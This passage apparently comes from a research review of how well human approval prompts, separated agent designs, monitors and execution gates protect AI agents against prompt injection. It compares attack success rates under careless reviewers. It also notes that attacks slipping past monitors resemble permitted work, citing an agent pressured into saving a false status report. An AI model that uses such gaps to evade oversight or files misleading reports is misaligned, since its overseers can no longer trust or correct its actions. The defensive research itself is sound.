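Kolluri and colleagues measured the reduction in approval load on ordinary tasks with no attack, so it holds even for a reviewer who approves everything. Fewer prompts also give people fewer chances to refuse something legitimate. People using the conventional prompt refused 8.3% of legitimate requests. At that rate, a person would wrongly withhold about four of the 48 approvals that the always-asking agent needed with o3-mini, and about one of PRUDENTIA's 16. But people may not read the remaining prompts more carefully. In Yan's experiment, cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people any better at refusing unrequested actions.

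The four agents are equally secure only if the reviewer stops every attack that reaches a prompt, as Kolluri and colleagues assumed. With a careless reviewer, the agent that always asks for approval has almost no protection beyond its model's own resistance, while a separated agent still prevents untrusted text from triggering actions without approval. In the *Trident* tests, attacks succeeded against FIDES about half as often as against an undefended agent, even when the researchers granted every approval request. Separation is therefore more important when the reviewer is weak, but the separated agent's approval prompts also become a serious weakness.

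The monitor's results with real models also hold, since they didn't involve a reviewer. The execution gate that Hossain and colleagues tested also stopped most unsafe actions without human help. Both defences depended on complete rules and an accurate record of what the agent was doing.

Adding a reviewer behind the monitor would lose most of its benefit if the person refused only 13.6% of harmful requests. With one chance per attack, the average harm would fall from 0.69 to about 0.60, instead of 0.26. Repeated requests would push it back towards 0.69, but no higher, because the monitor would still block everything else. Review alone would do much worse. Even with a limit of one request, it would reduce the success rate of an attack from 63% to only about 54%.

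Even these estimates may be optimistic, because Anthropic's testers saw a clearly dangerous command. The attacks that get past a good monitor look like permitted work. In Aljumaily and colleagues' pressure task, a person might see a request to save what looks like a routine status report. They could recognise that the report was false only if they knew the real pressure, so the prompt would need to show the sensor reading beside the agent's text.
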